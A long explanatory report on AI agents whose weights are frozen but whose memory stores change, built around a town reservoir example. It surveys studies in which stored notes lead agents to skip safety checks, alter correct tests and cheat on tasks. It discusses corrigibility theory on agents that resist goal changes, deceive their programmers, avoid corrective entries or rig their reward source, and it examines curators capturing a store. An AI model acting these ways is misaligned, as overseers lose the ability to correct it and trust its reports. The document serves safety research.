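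Another prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. Depending on the model, this prompt recovered 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost on the earlier events. But it would also give a reservoir agent that learned the old solvent limit of 15 in training a reason to reject the genuine new limit of 10. The town needs evidence from outside both the entry and the weights, because always trusting one over the other won't solve this problem.

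### Changing what the goal means

Even a completely accurate store can change what an agent pursues. Forethought points out that most goals depend on the agent's other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal if the meaning of those concepts shifts. It connects this to a problem de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which arises when an agent's ontology, its model of what the world contains, changes. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model of physics that doesn't mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

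De Blanc's proposed repair is to translate between the two models. Write U for the function that scores each state in the old model, and φ for a function that maps each state in the new model to one or more states in the old, with probabilities. The agent then scores a new state s by the expected value of

U(φ(s))

To find φ, a program searches for the translation that lets each model best predict the other's description of what actions do and what the sensors show.

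In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second place to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third places. This preserved the goal, because the right-hand end still scored 1 and everywhere else scored 0.

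This case is easy because the sensors identify the right-hand end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old third place, the same translation would give the new fourth place a score of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, so the agent would count standing in the middle as half a success, even though nobody specified that. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. A language model also has no explicit U to translate.

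Defining the goal by what the agent senses avoids the translation. The town could tell the agent to keep its cloudiness sensor's reading low, which would mean the same under any theory of chemistry. De Blanc rejects this approach because a signal is only a proxy for the change that people want, and the agent may manipulate the signal. The reservoir agent could, for example, run clean water past the sensor.

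The town therefore has to rely on the word "safe". If chemists discover that two permitted substances combine into a poison, the agent should treat the combination as unsafe. An entry that describes cloudiness as purely a matter of appearance could narrow what the agent counts as unsafe in the same way.

### A fresh judge still needs a summary

Forethought suggests that an institution could settle such questions by storing its goal as a mind, such as an AI system built to interpret the founding rules, and starting a fresh copy whenever a case is unclear. The copy won't have drifted during years of work. But if the world has changed, the copy must first learn a great deal, and different summaries of the same situation could lead it to different judgments.

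An agent with frozen weights begins every session with the same weights the town approved, and it relies on the entries it retrieves for a summary of everything that has happened since. Whoever writes and ranks those entries can therefore influence what the agent decides.

It is also hard to distinguish drift from learning, and Forethought says the answer depends on the goal. It gives three reasons to suspect that an agent's values have drifted:

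1. The agent's wishes contradict the original values so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
2. A less-informed copy of the agent, given a short and faithful summary of those wishes, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
3. The agent's judgment changes with the order of the arguments, or with some other detail that the agent itself considers irrelevant.

The town can test for the last two because it still has the original weights. It could start the agent with its first-day store, describe the current policy on reopening intakes, and ask whether the agent objects. It could also shuffle the retrieved entries and see whether the decision changes.

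But an objection would not settle the matter. Suppose chemists find that the usual chlorine dose reacts with a new pollutant to form a poison, and the agent lowers the dose. The version with the first day's store might object that the agent is neglecting disinfection. To judge the case fairly, that version would have to learn the new chemistry, and someone would have to decide how to explain it.

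### Instructions and goals in the store

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that stored experience can change an agent's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. Herd expects developers to give agents memory because an agent that can't learn at work, like a person who can't form new memories, would struggle in most office jobs. Some of what agents then learn will affect how they apply their values. For example, an agent whose core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest to people would apply them very differently if it concluded that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. The agent might also learn how to hide its actions.

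The first example redefines a goal, while the second gives the agent a skill that could serve a new goal. Herd expects the effects to build up if agents reflect on their own values and save their conclusions, because each session can start from the conclusions of the last. The agent's values might then become stable and coherent. It is hard to predict whether that would be good or bad, and it might depend on which conclusions came first. Herd considers three kinds of memory. Further training would change the weights, but retrieval and summaries carried forward in the model's input work with frozen weights.

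Commenting on Herd's post, a reader called plex agreed and went further, calling this one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd replied that aligning the underlying model still matters, since the agent runs on it, but that current methods probably leave a gap. Another reader, StanislavKrym, suggested that an obedient system might conclude that its widespread use harms humanity and stop cooperating. Herd thought this was one of many possible outcomes.

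The evidence at the time was thin. Herd mentioned chatbots that had claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but called for proper experiments because the reports were anecdotal. The commenters' experiences with ChatGPT's memory differed. Raphael Roche felt that the model came to share Roche's values as its file of notes filled up. The writer gwern thought a later version of the memory was ordinary retrieval with a summary of the user, and hadn't noticed any clear, large benefit.

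Experiments have since supported parts of the argument. Lin and colleagues cite work by Das and others in which agents given misaligned goals passed those goals on to later agents through stored files.

### What happens as a store fills up

An agent's behaviour can change without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed while an agent worked through a set of real software bugs three times and saved the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison agent had no stored text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long text about coding would have done so.

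Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, giving the agent ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. In a separate set of hand-written cases, a medical agent whose stored history favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Telling agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules helped only partly, raising the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

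To measure the effect of a growing store, researchers have to separate it from changes in the agent's work. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company that was then approaching collapse. The agent's safety violations accumulated over time, but so did those of the same agent without a store, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore took a snapshot of the store after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each snapshot, without saving anything from the tests. They counted a violation only if the agent answered the same request safely without a store and they could trace the unsafe content to an entry in the store.

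In two simulated offices, with about 4,000 interactions each, violations generally became more common as the store grew. They reached 30–50% in designs that searched the whole store, but stayed mostly at 10–20% in one that favoured recent text. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, violations were less common but showed the same upward trend. The trend remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so its main cause was the store's contents.

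Summaries made the problem worse. One agent had summarized two employees' severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, as a single range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the original emails. A town could test its reservoir agent the same way, by running a fixed set of test cases on every new snapshot.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a program that predicts violations from the retrieved entries before the agent replies. It caught at least 97% of them, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

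### From one request to a standing rule

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied how harmless requests turn into harmful rules. In one experiment, an agent did a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note about the session. The researchers loaded that note into a new session and gave the agent a high-stakes task in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Other experiments used notes from different kinds of harmless sessions.

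| Session behind the note | Later behaviour | Model | Without note | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks not to be consulted on a chore | Takes a high-stakes action without the necessary check | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| Same | Same | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |
| User complains of uncritical feedback | Finds flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent correctly updates outdated software tests | Alters a correct test so that it no longer detects a fault | Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
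| Same | Cheats on an impossible coding task | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Same | Same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Some of the damage came from how the agents wrote their notes. A language-model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. One was an instruction not to ask before taking actions, ending "Just proceed." When a user asked only for speed on a single chore, the agents usually stored a standing goal that nobody had tried to add. The judge classified 77–99% of the resulting notes as standing goals, depending on the model.

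Better notes would not solve the whole problem. When the researchers replaced the note with the full transcript of the chore, which preserved the context of the user's request, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still took unsafe actions in 10–60% of episodes. How broadly a note was worded didn't consistently predict how much harm it did, so an auditor can't judge the risk by reading the notes alone.

Nearly all the models tested were versions of Claude. The researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects. They also loaded the notes directly, so in practice an agent that has to search for its notes might find the harmful ones less often.

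Fable 5's cheating rates were nearly identical, so the effect isn't inevitable. But a model that resists one kind of entry won't necessarily resist another. With notes from users who wanted stricter feedback, the same model reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

Stored personal preferences can also affect decisions they shouldn't. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored preferences such as impatience or a wish to save money. In 105 scenarios designed as a stress test, the models chose worse tool settings in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the stored text was neutral. At the reservoir, a note that an engineer likes to save money might lead the agent to use too little chlorine.

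True records can mislead in a similar way. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents underestimate a risk when their stored examples include only the times when taking it turned out well. If the town reopened intake B early after ten storms and nobody fell ill, ten accurate records could make early reopening look safe when it is dangerous.

### What "fixed goals" can mean

Because the weights are frozen, the same input and retrieved entries give the same probabilities in year ten as on the first day. The town can therefore restore the original agent by removing the store, which it could not do with an official who had changed over ten years.

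A goal is fixed in a more useful sense if the agent keeps to it whatever the store contains. Let 𝓜 be the set of all stores that the agent could end up with under the town's rules. In the notation used earlier, the town would want to know, for an action a in situation x, the lowest and highest values of

p_θ( a | x, R(x, M) ) for M in 𝓜

In the solvent example, the agent had a 0.05 chance of closing the intake when it read the old limit and a 0.95 chance when it read the new one, so whoever controls the store almost entirely determines whether the intake closes. If no possible store could raise the chance of releasing untreated water above 0.001, the town could reasonably call the agent's commitment not to release it fixed. The same agent can have some commitments that are nearly fixed and others that depend almost entirely on its latest notes.

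Nobody can test every possible store. Tests on old snapshots cover past stores, and researchers can write hostile entries to explore others. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that the tests should also include ordinary, well-meant entries from unrelated work. The town would have to test the complete agent, because testing the model alone can be misleading. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with their actions as agents in matching situations, and found that the same model could show very different priorities in the two settings.

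The town can make some commitments independent of the store by enforcing them outside the model. Software on the valves could keep an intake closed while the water is too cloudy, whatever the agent decides. This works only for conditions that someone can specify in advance and a working sensor can measure. The cloudiness limit is also part of the software, so when the health authority lowers it, someone must be authorized to change the software.

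## Correcting a locked-in agent through its store

The town can rewrite the software on its valves, but it has frozen the agent's weights and the instructions that state its goal. If the agent is wrong about the water, or the goal turns out to be badly worded, the store is the only part of the agent the town can still change. Editing the store corrects mistaken beliefs much more easily than it corrects a mistaken goal.

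### Why a fixed goal makes true entries welcome

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to have its beliefs corrected. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains both arguments. Good's proof concerns an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the agent gives up nothing to get evidence, looking at it before choosing never lowers the agent's expected utility.

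Suppose chemists have discovered a new contaminant, and the reservoir agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it has reached intake B. Opening the intake is worth 10 if the water is clean and −100 if it is contaminated. Keeping it closed is worth 0. With no further evidence, opening has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

so the agent keeps the intake closed and expects 0. Now the laboratory adds a test result to the store. The test detects 90% of contaminated water and wrongly flags 10% of clean water. Opening the intake contributes this much to the expected value in each case:

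result clear: 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2

result flagged: 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −17.2

The agent opens the intake after a clear result and keeps it closed after a flagged one, so it expects 5.2 + 0 = 5.2. The two figures for opening still add up to −12. The agent gains because it can choose the better action for each result, instead of one action for both. If f(j, k) is what action j contributes when the result is k, the general rule is

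Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result. Good added that consulting one's own records counts as an observation, so the argument applies to reading old entries as well as collecting new ones.

The result has exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reliable predictor who has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she didn't, and left the other box empty. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which was worth only $0.50 by your original estimate. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that the result also fails for some agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead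 of single values. A laboratory report on the reservoir is a safer case than the boxes, because the contamination doesn't depend on whether anyone expected the agent to read the report.

A language model doesn't calculate expected utilities, so Good's result describes what the agent has reason to do given its goal, which may differ from what it actually does. The agent also has to know how reliable the test is, as the judge did in the prosecutor example.

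### Why an entry that changes the goal is different

Good's proof assumes that the agent uses the same goal before and after it reads the evidence. Suppose flushing the reservoir with river water makes the reservoir water safer to drink but leaves less water for fish. The town originally cared only about drinking water but now wants the agent to protect the fish too.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
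|---|---|---|
| Full flush | 10 | 2 |
| Half flush | 6 | 8 |

The agent chooses the full flush, which it values at 10. If an entry changed its goal, it would choose the half flush, which it values at only 6 under its current goal. Accepting the entry therefore looks to the agent like a loss of 4.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that any agent that maximises a utility function U will rate a change to another function, U*, by how well the result serves U, and will nearly always find it worse. Learning that its programmers meant to give it U* all along doesn't help, because this doesn't change U. The agent also has an incentive to deceive them, for example by acting as if it had already adopted U*. An agent with a store could resist quietly, by never searching for the entry meant to correct it or by leaving that entry out of the next summary.

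Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't remove the incentive to resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Penalties for deception don't remove the incentive either, because the agent would then benefit from finding ways to mislead people that don't meet the definition of deception.

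This argument concerns an idealised agent, whereas the goals of today's language models often change too easily. The Claude models that turned one user's request for speed into a standing goal showed no sign of resisting the change. But protecting an agent's goal from hostile entries also prevents legitimate entries from changing it. If no possible store can raise the agent's chance of releasing untreated water above 0.001, the town can't use the store to get it to release some for fighting a fire.

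### A goal that defers to a source

An agent can be both firm and correctable if its original goal refers to something that people can change. Before freezing anything, the town could have told the agent to manage the reservoir according to the health board's latest signed text. When the board adds the fish, the agent's goal stays the same, and the agent learns from the entry what that goal now requires. The half flush scores 8 and the full flush 2, so Good's result applies again and the agent has a reason to read the board's text.

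In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought says it may be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The town has to build such a source into the agent from the start, because an agent without one would judge a later proposal to add it by its original goal. The town wants the agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, a behaviour Carey and Everitt (2023) describe in *Human Control*. Researchers call this corrigibility, and Nayebi (2026) presents it as a more neutral target than trying to specify all human values.

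A channel for the board's amendments could work like this:

1. The board votes on a text, signs it and publishes it in the witnessed log.
2. Software outside the model checks the signature and confirms that this is the latest text.
3. The software places the text between special markers at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it.
4. The software removes those markers, and close imitations of them, from everything else the model reads.

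Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) describes a similar channel for a different purpose. An AI company would promise never to deceive its models in any statement between two "honesty tags", except in training data and some security tests. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. The company would also train models to distinguish the real tags from near copies. A locked-in agent would need this training before its weights are frozen.

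The signature check has to happen outside the model. In *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025), Lukas Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check internally. The agent therefore has to trust the software that inserts the text, and anyone who controls that software can forge an amendment without the board's key.

The agent may also try to influence the source. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. The child has learned nothing from the answer and has in effect chosen its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, and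 show that an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it is considering in order to steer the outcome.

An agent can also manipulate a process when it can't change the odds. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

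The reservoir agent could rig its goal if the instructions named two boards and one was more lenient. With a single board, it could still write reports that made a strict limit look unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. The town could get closer to meeting that standard by having the board meet on fixed dates and rely on an independent laboratory instead of the agent's summaries. The agent would still have some influence, since its decisions affect the water that the laboratory samples.

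The agent's original instructions also need to cover what happens to the channel if the board loses its key, merges with another body or votes to abolish the channel. The agent will apply whatever rules they contain for these cases, or guess if there are none.

### What corrections did for frozen models

The bank experiment in *Learning on the Job* shows how well corrections can work when the agent has no reason to resist them. Tablan and colleagues graded almost all of the 97 tasks by checking whether the bank's database ended in the correct state. The store began empty. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so it dealt with many other customers before it saw the same problem again.

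In the "experience" condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record what to avoid but not a guess at the right answer. In the "instruction" condition, after a failure the agent also received the correct actions and a comparison with its own. It then wrote a rule, which software rejected if it left out an important exact value, such as a product name.

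| Condition | Mistral Large: attempts that succeeded | Mistral Large: tasks solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5: attempts that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 5: tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Experience | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instruction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |
| Other model's finished store | 28.9% | 51 of 97 | 31.4% | 46 of 97 |

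The gains appeared only after the agents had received feedback. With instruction, Mistral went from 9 tasks solved on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48. With experience alone, Mistral went from 5 to 14. The agents without a store did not improve.

Giving an agent the right actions after each failure often didn't fix the problem. Without a store, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. With instruction, it solved 22 of those at least once and failed the other 62 on all four attempts. Sonnet never solved 57 tasks without a store, and it solved 28 of those with instruction. Even after Mistral solved a task with instruction, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% with experience. A town that corrects its reservoir agent should therefore repeat the test several times before it treats a fault as repaired.

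When the models swapped the stores they had built with instruction, Mistral did better with Sonnet's store than with its own, mainly because Sonnet had solved many more tasks and so had more to pass on. With the other model's store, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had, although for one model there were only seven such tasks. The town could therefore keep most of its corrections if it replaced the agent's model, as long as it tested the new model with them.

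Each condition ran only once, and the feedback was always right. More importantly, the models didn't resist the corrections, which described how to do what they were already trying to do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent that objects to a change in its values.

The design would also give such an agent several ways to avoid a correction, because the agent decides when to search the store, with only a reminder to do so, and writes its own lessons. A reluctant agent could copy every required value into a rule but describe the situation so narrowly that the rule never applies. To test for resistance, researchers could give a model corrections that conflict with a preference from its training, then measure separately whether it records them accurately, searches for them and follows them.

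### Acting as if an event could not happen

If an agent is likely to resist a correction, its owner may be tempted to work around its goal by controlling what it takes into account. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a way to do this without deceiving the agent. They call it effective disbelief, because the agent acts as if some event Z could never happen while knowing that it could.

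The method gives the agent a constant reward c whenever Z happens and its normal reward R otherwise. The expected reward from an action a is then

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × E[ R | a, not Z ]

where P(Z) is the probability of Z and E means the expected value. If the agent can't influence Z, the first term is the same whatever it does. It can improve only the second term, which covers the cases where Z doesn't happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to a coin toss. Someone who will receive the same amount whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like someone who is certain of tails.

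Their main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are under age, and appearance matches true age group only two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of visitors, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot for it. Because checks are rare, the robot expects a reward of 0.99 per visitor if it gives everyone a wristband, and about 0.50 if it judges honestly by appearance. The remedy is to make the robot disbelieve that any visitor will go unchecked, so that it considers only the cases with a check. In those cases, giving everyone a wristband is worth 0 and judging by appearance is worth 1/6, so the robot judges honestly. The same method could make a reservoir agent treat every dose as if an inspector would test it.

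The agent must not be able to influence the event. Soares and colleagues analyse a related method that makes an agent act as if nobody will press its shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it ignores the case where the button is pressed. Such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

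Effective disbelief also works by changing the reward, which the town can no longer do once the agent's weights are frozen. The town could get the same behaviour by falsely recording in the store that inspectors test every dose. If the agent has an amendment channel, the town would do better to openly instruct it to choose each dose as if an inspector were going to test it. The agent would then know both the true inspection rate and the rule it has to follow.

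### What a lie would gain and what it would cost

If the agent is about to open intake B for a bad reason and won't accept the town's argument, a false entry reporting a jammed valve might stop it within seconds. The models that accepted almost every planted sentence in the earlier tests would probably accept this one too.

A false entry causes problems later. An agent that believes the valve has jammed will plan around it, perhaps by overusing the other intake, and may write the false fault into its maintenance summaries. The entry also needs a false source, so an auditor who later finds it can't easily tell whether the town or an attacker planted it. Withholding the truth also does harm. In the contaminant example, hiding the laboratory's report lowers the expected value from 5.2 to 0.

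Finnveden's case for honesty is mainly about trust. He expects that developers may accidentally build AIs with goals that differ from theirs, and wants people to be able to offer such AIs credible deals, such as payment for revealing a hidden goal. An AI has good reason to doubt any offer, because people control its memories and inputs and routinely test it with invented situations. The Redwood Research post proposes three policies, which a developer could combine:

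- Never deceive AIs about deals or in situations that closely resemble them.
- Always be honest when a designated "honesty string" is present.
- Compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them, and keep the model weights and, ideally, the prompts needed to work out what they are owed.

Finnveden would still let developers give models false instructions for making weapons, hide the details of safety measures and test models with fake opportunities to misbehave. Developers could keep most of the benefit by telling the AI that some of its information on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. The AI would then be uncertain but, in his view, no longer deceived. The reservoir's store could similarly include a note that the town keeps inspection dates out of it.

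Being honest with a model limits the tests that researchers can run. Finnveden accepts that a developer cannot both test a model with every plausible kind of lie and communicate credibly with it, but he thinks few models will need to serve both purposes.

Trust is harder to build with a frozen agent. Finnveden hopes that future models will read about a company's promises in their training data, where extensive public discussion would be difficult to fake. An agent frozen today can learn about later promises, and whether they were kept, only through a store the town controls. The town should therefore make its promises before it freezes the weights, and let outside witnesses publish later evidence that the agent can look up.

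A long-lived agent also has more time to discover a lie. If it has a 5% chance each year of finding evidence against a false entry, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten years and 79% after thirty. The town could roll back the store to make the agent forget the discovery, but the log would record the rollback, and residents and auditors would remember. If the agent reads in the log that the town has lied about valves, it has reason to doubt the next genuine warning about one.

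The town should therefore use false entries only in emergencies when nobody can close the valve by hand or switch the agent off. It should correct the entry and disclose the lie as soon as the danger has passed.

Omission can also protect a bad goal from correction. Forethought points out that a very conservative institution could shield its AI systems from any input that might make their values drift, and in the extreme could halt progress in philosophy. Every entry in an agent's store might then be true, but the agent would never see the arguments for changing its goal.

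### Which faults the store can reach

An entry can repair a fault only if the model receives it when the agent is making a decision, interprets it correctly, and has a reason to act on it, or at least a habit of doing so. Old entries and summaries that contradict it also have to be removed.

| Fault | Can an entry repair it? |
|---|---|
| The agent uses an old solvent limit | Usually, if the new limit reaches the model and nothing in the store contradicts it |
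| The agent follows a poor procedure | Often, but the town has to test the new one repeatedly |
| The goal leaves out the fish | Reliably only if the goal defers to a source that can add them |
| The agent's trained goal conflicts with the correction | Not reliably, because the agent may avoid or reinterpret the entry |
| The model can't do the task even with the right answer | No |
| A secret phrase in the input switches off the model's refusals | No, because the fault is in the model's own files |

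The agent also uses its frozen weights to interpret corrections. If the board writes that the agent must protect "river life" and the model interprets this as fish but not insects, the board can send a clearer text. But the model may misread later texts too, and the board can't clarify a misreading until someone notices it.

The town can limit the damage from the faults in the last three rows with controls outside the model. To remove the faults, it has to retrain the model, replace it or shut the agent down. Any of these ends the lock-in, and each is possible only if the people who set up the agent left someone with the power to do it.

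## How control of the store can capture an agent

The signed channel that lets a health board correct the reservoir agent would work equally well for anyone who took over the board. The town's other ways of correcting the agent have the same weakness, because the agent can't tell why somebody added or removed an entry, or moved one up the search results. Correction means that people entitled to change the agent's behaviour do so openly, and that others can challenge them. An agent is captured when somebody controls it without being entitled to, or hides how they use their control.

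Someone can capture an agent without breaking into its store. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) concerns assistants whose operator owns the system and harms customers through fluent advice. Developers train such models to put the operator's instructions above the customer's, so the operator can steer them by using the system as designed. The lawful curator of a store can similarly steer an agent by selecting, omitting, ranking and summarising entries, without forging any.

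### A slow capture in which every entry is true

Suppose the manager of the waterworks earns a bonus for keeping pumping costs low. While intake B is closed, the town has to pump water from a distant well, so the manager would like the agent to reopen the intake three hours after a storm instead of six. The agent will reopen it that early only if the entries it reads suggest at most a 15% chance of cloudy water.

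At the start, the store holds laboratory samples from 50 storms, each taken three hours after the rain. The water was still cloudy after 3 of the 30 summer storms and 12 of the 20 winter ones.

| Year | What the manager does | Reason given | What the agent can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | None | Cloudy after 15 of 50 storms (30%) |
| 2–4 | Samples only in summer, which adds 30 storms | Winter call-outs are expensive | Cloudy after 18 of 80 storms (22.5%) |
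| 5 | Moves the first 50 samples to an archive that the agent doesn't search | Old entries slow the search | Cloudy after 3 of 30 storms (10%) |
| 6 | Has the software summarise the remaining samples | One sentence is easier to use than 30 records | "Clear within three hours after 27 of the last 30 sampled storms" |
| 7 | Ranks laboratory summaries above residents' complaints | Laboratory data are more reliable | The same sentence, but no winter reports of brown water |

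In January of year 8, a storm hits and the agent reopens the intake after three hours. It has estimated a 10% chance of cloudy water, but the chance is 60%, judging by the archived winter samples.

The store passes every check. The log is consistent, the summary traces back to 30 genuine samples, and the manager had the authority to make each decision and signed it. A proof of the search would show that it followed its rules. The agent also reasoned sensibly from what it read. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, though, the agent didn't know how the evidence was chosen, and the summary omitted the fact that all 30 storms came in summer.

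An auditor could expose the problem by restoring the archive and rerunning the January decision. The agent would then find cloudy water after 18 of 80 storms and wait. But the auditor has to think of trying this, since no entry is wrong and no single step would have opened the intake. The log should therefore include every change to the rules for sampling, archiving, summarising and ranking, and the auditor should test the combined effect of all changes since the last audit.

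A manager with no bonus and no plan, who was only trying to save money and tidy the store, could have produced the same log. Intent matters when the town decides whether to dismiss the manager, but the water is equally cloudy either way, so auditors should look for the effect first.

### Keeping arguments out

A third use of control over the store is entrenchment, which means protecting the agent's present goal from any change, even an improvement. Forethought imagines a very conservative institution that would do this by shielding its AI systems from certain arguments. If an argument made those systems disagree with one another, or with earlier versions of themselves, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option for the immediate decision. It could then build a weak AI system to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. In this way, values that would prove incoherent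 on reflection could last indefinitely.

Forethought points out that these measures prevent both drift, which most institutions would want to avoid, and the changes that come from reflection and learning, which it hopes many would welcome.

At the reservoir, the engineers who set up the agent might filter out any entry containing doubts about chlorine, proposals for a different safety standard or arguments for replacing the agent. They could call this a defence against poisoning, and it might even run on the same software as a real one. An outside board could tell the difference by giving the filter pairs of entries with the same kind of source and quality of evidence but opposite conclusions. A filter based on source and evidence should treat both entries alike, while one designed to protect the goal will tend to reject the entry that threatens it. The board would also need to read the rejected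 entries, so the town has to keep them.

### How a group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian Wikipedia is a well-documented case of capture by curators. Each language edition of Wikipedia is a growing store that volunteers write and govern, and anyone can read the earlier versions of an article. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators ran the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people from the Croatian and Serbian editions and from Wikipedia's wider organisation to find out how this happened.

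On paper, Wikipedia divides its powers among several roles.

| Role | Power | In the Croatian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrat | Appoints and removes administrators | One member of the group was for a time almost the only active bureaucrat |
| Administrator | Can block users from editing | A leading member installed friends, and the group used fake accounts to rig elections |
| Checkuser | Sees technical data that can expose fake accounts | The same leading member installed two, and one eventually fabricated data |

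The group agreed on its positions in private chats and then presented them as settled. Administrators blocked critics. In one case, they cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out far-right bias. The edition had no written policy on blocking and no procedure for removing an administrator who abused the role.

The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, shows how they used this control. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures. Some of this was false, but much of the distortion came from how sources were chosen and weighted, which the curator of an agent's store can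 also control.

Editors began complaining in about 2007 and newspapers took up the story in 2010, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newsletter. Wikipedia's global process for such complaints didn't resolve the problem, and volunteers from across the projects didn't ban the group's leader from all of them until November 2020. Other administrators lost their positions. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment that called the case "project capture". The expert warned that banned administrators could return under new names and recommended choosing administrators jointly with the other editions in closely related languages. The Foundation's head of trust and safety admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

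The repair was slow. By July 2022 the new administrators had written basic rules for their own conduct, but in October a policy on blocking was still a proposal. One new administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that dealing with vandalism took up much of the time needed for writing rules.

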